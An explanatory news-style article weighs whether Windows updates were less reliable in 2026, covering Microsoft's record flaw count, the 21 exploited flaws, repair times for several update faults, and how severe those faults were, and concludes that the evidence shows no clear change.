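Microsoft fixed far more security flaws in 2026 than in any earlier year. The total mostly reflects how many flaws people and AI found. Many had probably been in the code for years, and fixing them makes Windows safer if the fixes work.

By the end of November, Microsoft had marked 21 of the year's flaws as exploited by attackers, close to the 23 in the same months of 2025, according to KBY Technologies. This count is a useful measure of the danger from attackers, but it does not show whether updates broke PCs.

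There seems to be no consistent yearly count of faulty updates. Microsoft's lists of known issues cover different versions of Windows, and each issue gets one entry, whether the problem is a misnamed file in a dialog or a PC that won't start. Microsoft also adds and removes entries over time.

Repair times have not clearly fallen. Microsoft fixed the Recycle Bin fault 14 days after the update that caused it, the game crashes after 16 days and the Office fault after 35, compared with 28 for the January shutdown fault. Earlier repairs ranged from six days, for the server faults of January 2022, to nine months, for the fault that stopped Linux from starting. The disc-burning driver will add a long repair to the 2026 list, but a few well-known cases are not a fair sample of any year's repairs.

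The faults of 2026 were not clearly more severe either. PCs failed to start after updates in both January and the autumn, but Microsoft has not said how many. None of the confirmed faults is known to have deleted users' files as the October 2018 update did. The evidence therefore doesn't show that Windows updates were less reliable in 2026 than in earlier years, or that Microsoft's quality programme had made them more reliable.

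Microsoft was due to stop updating the last supported editions of version 23H2 on 10 November 2026, so that version will be little help in later comparisons.
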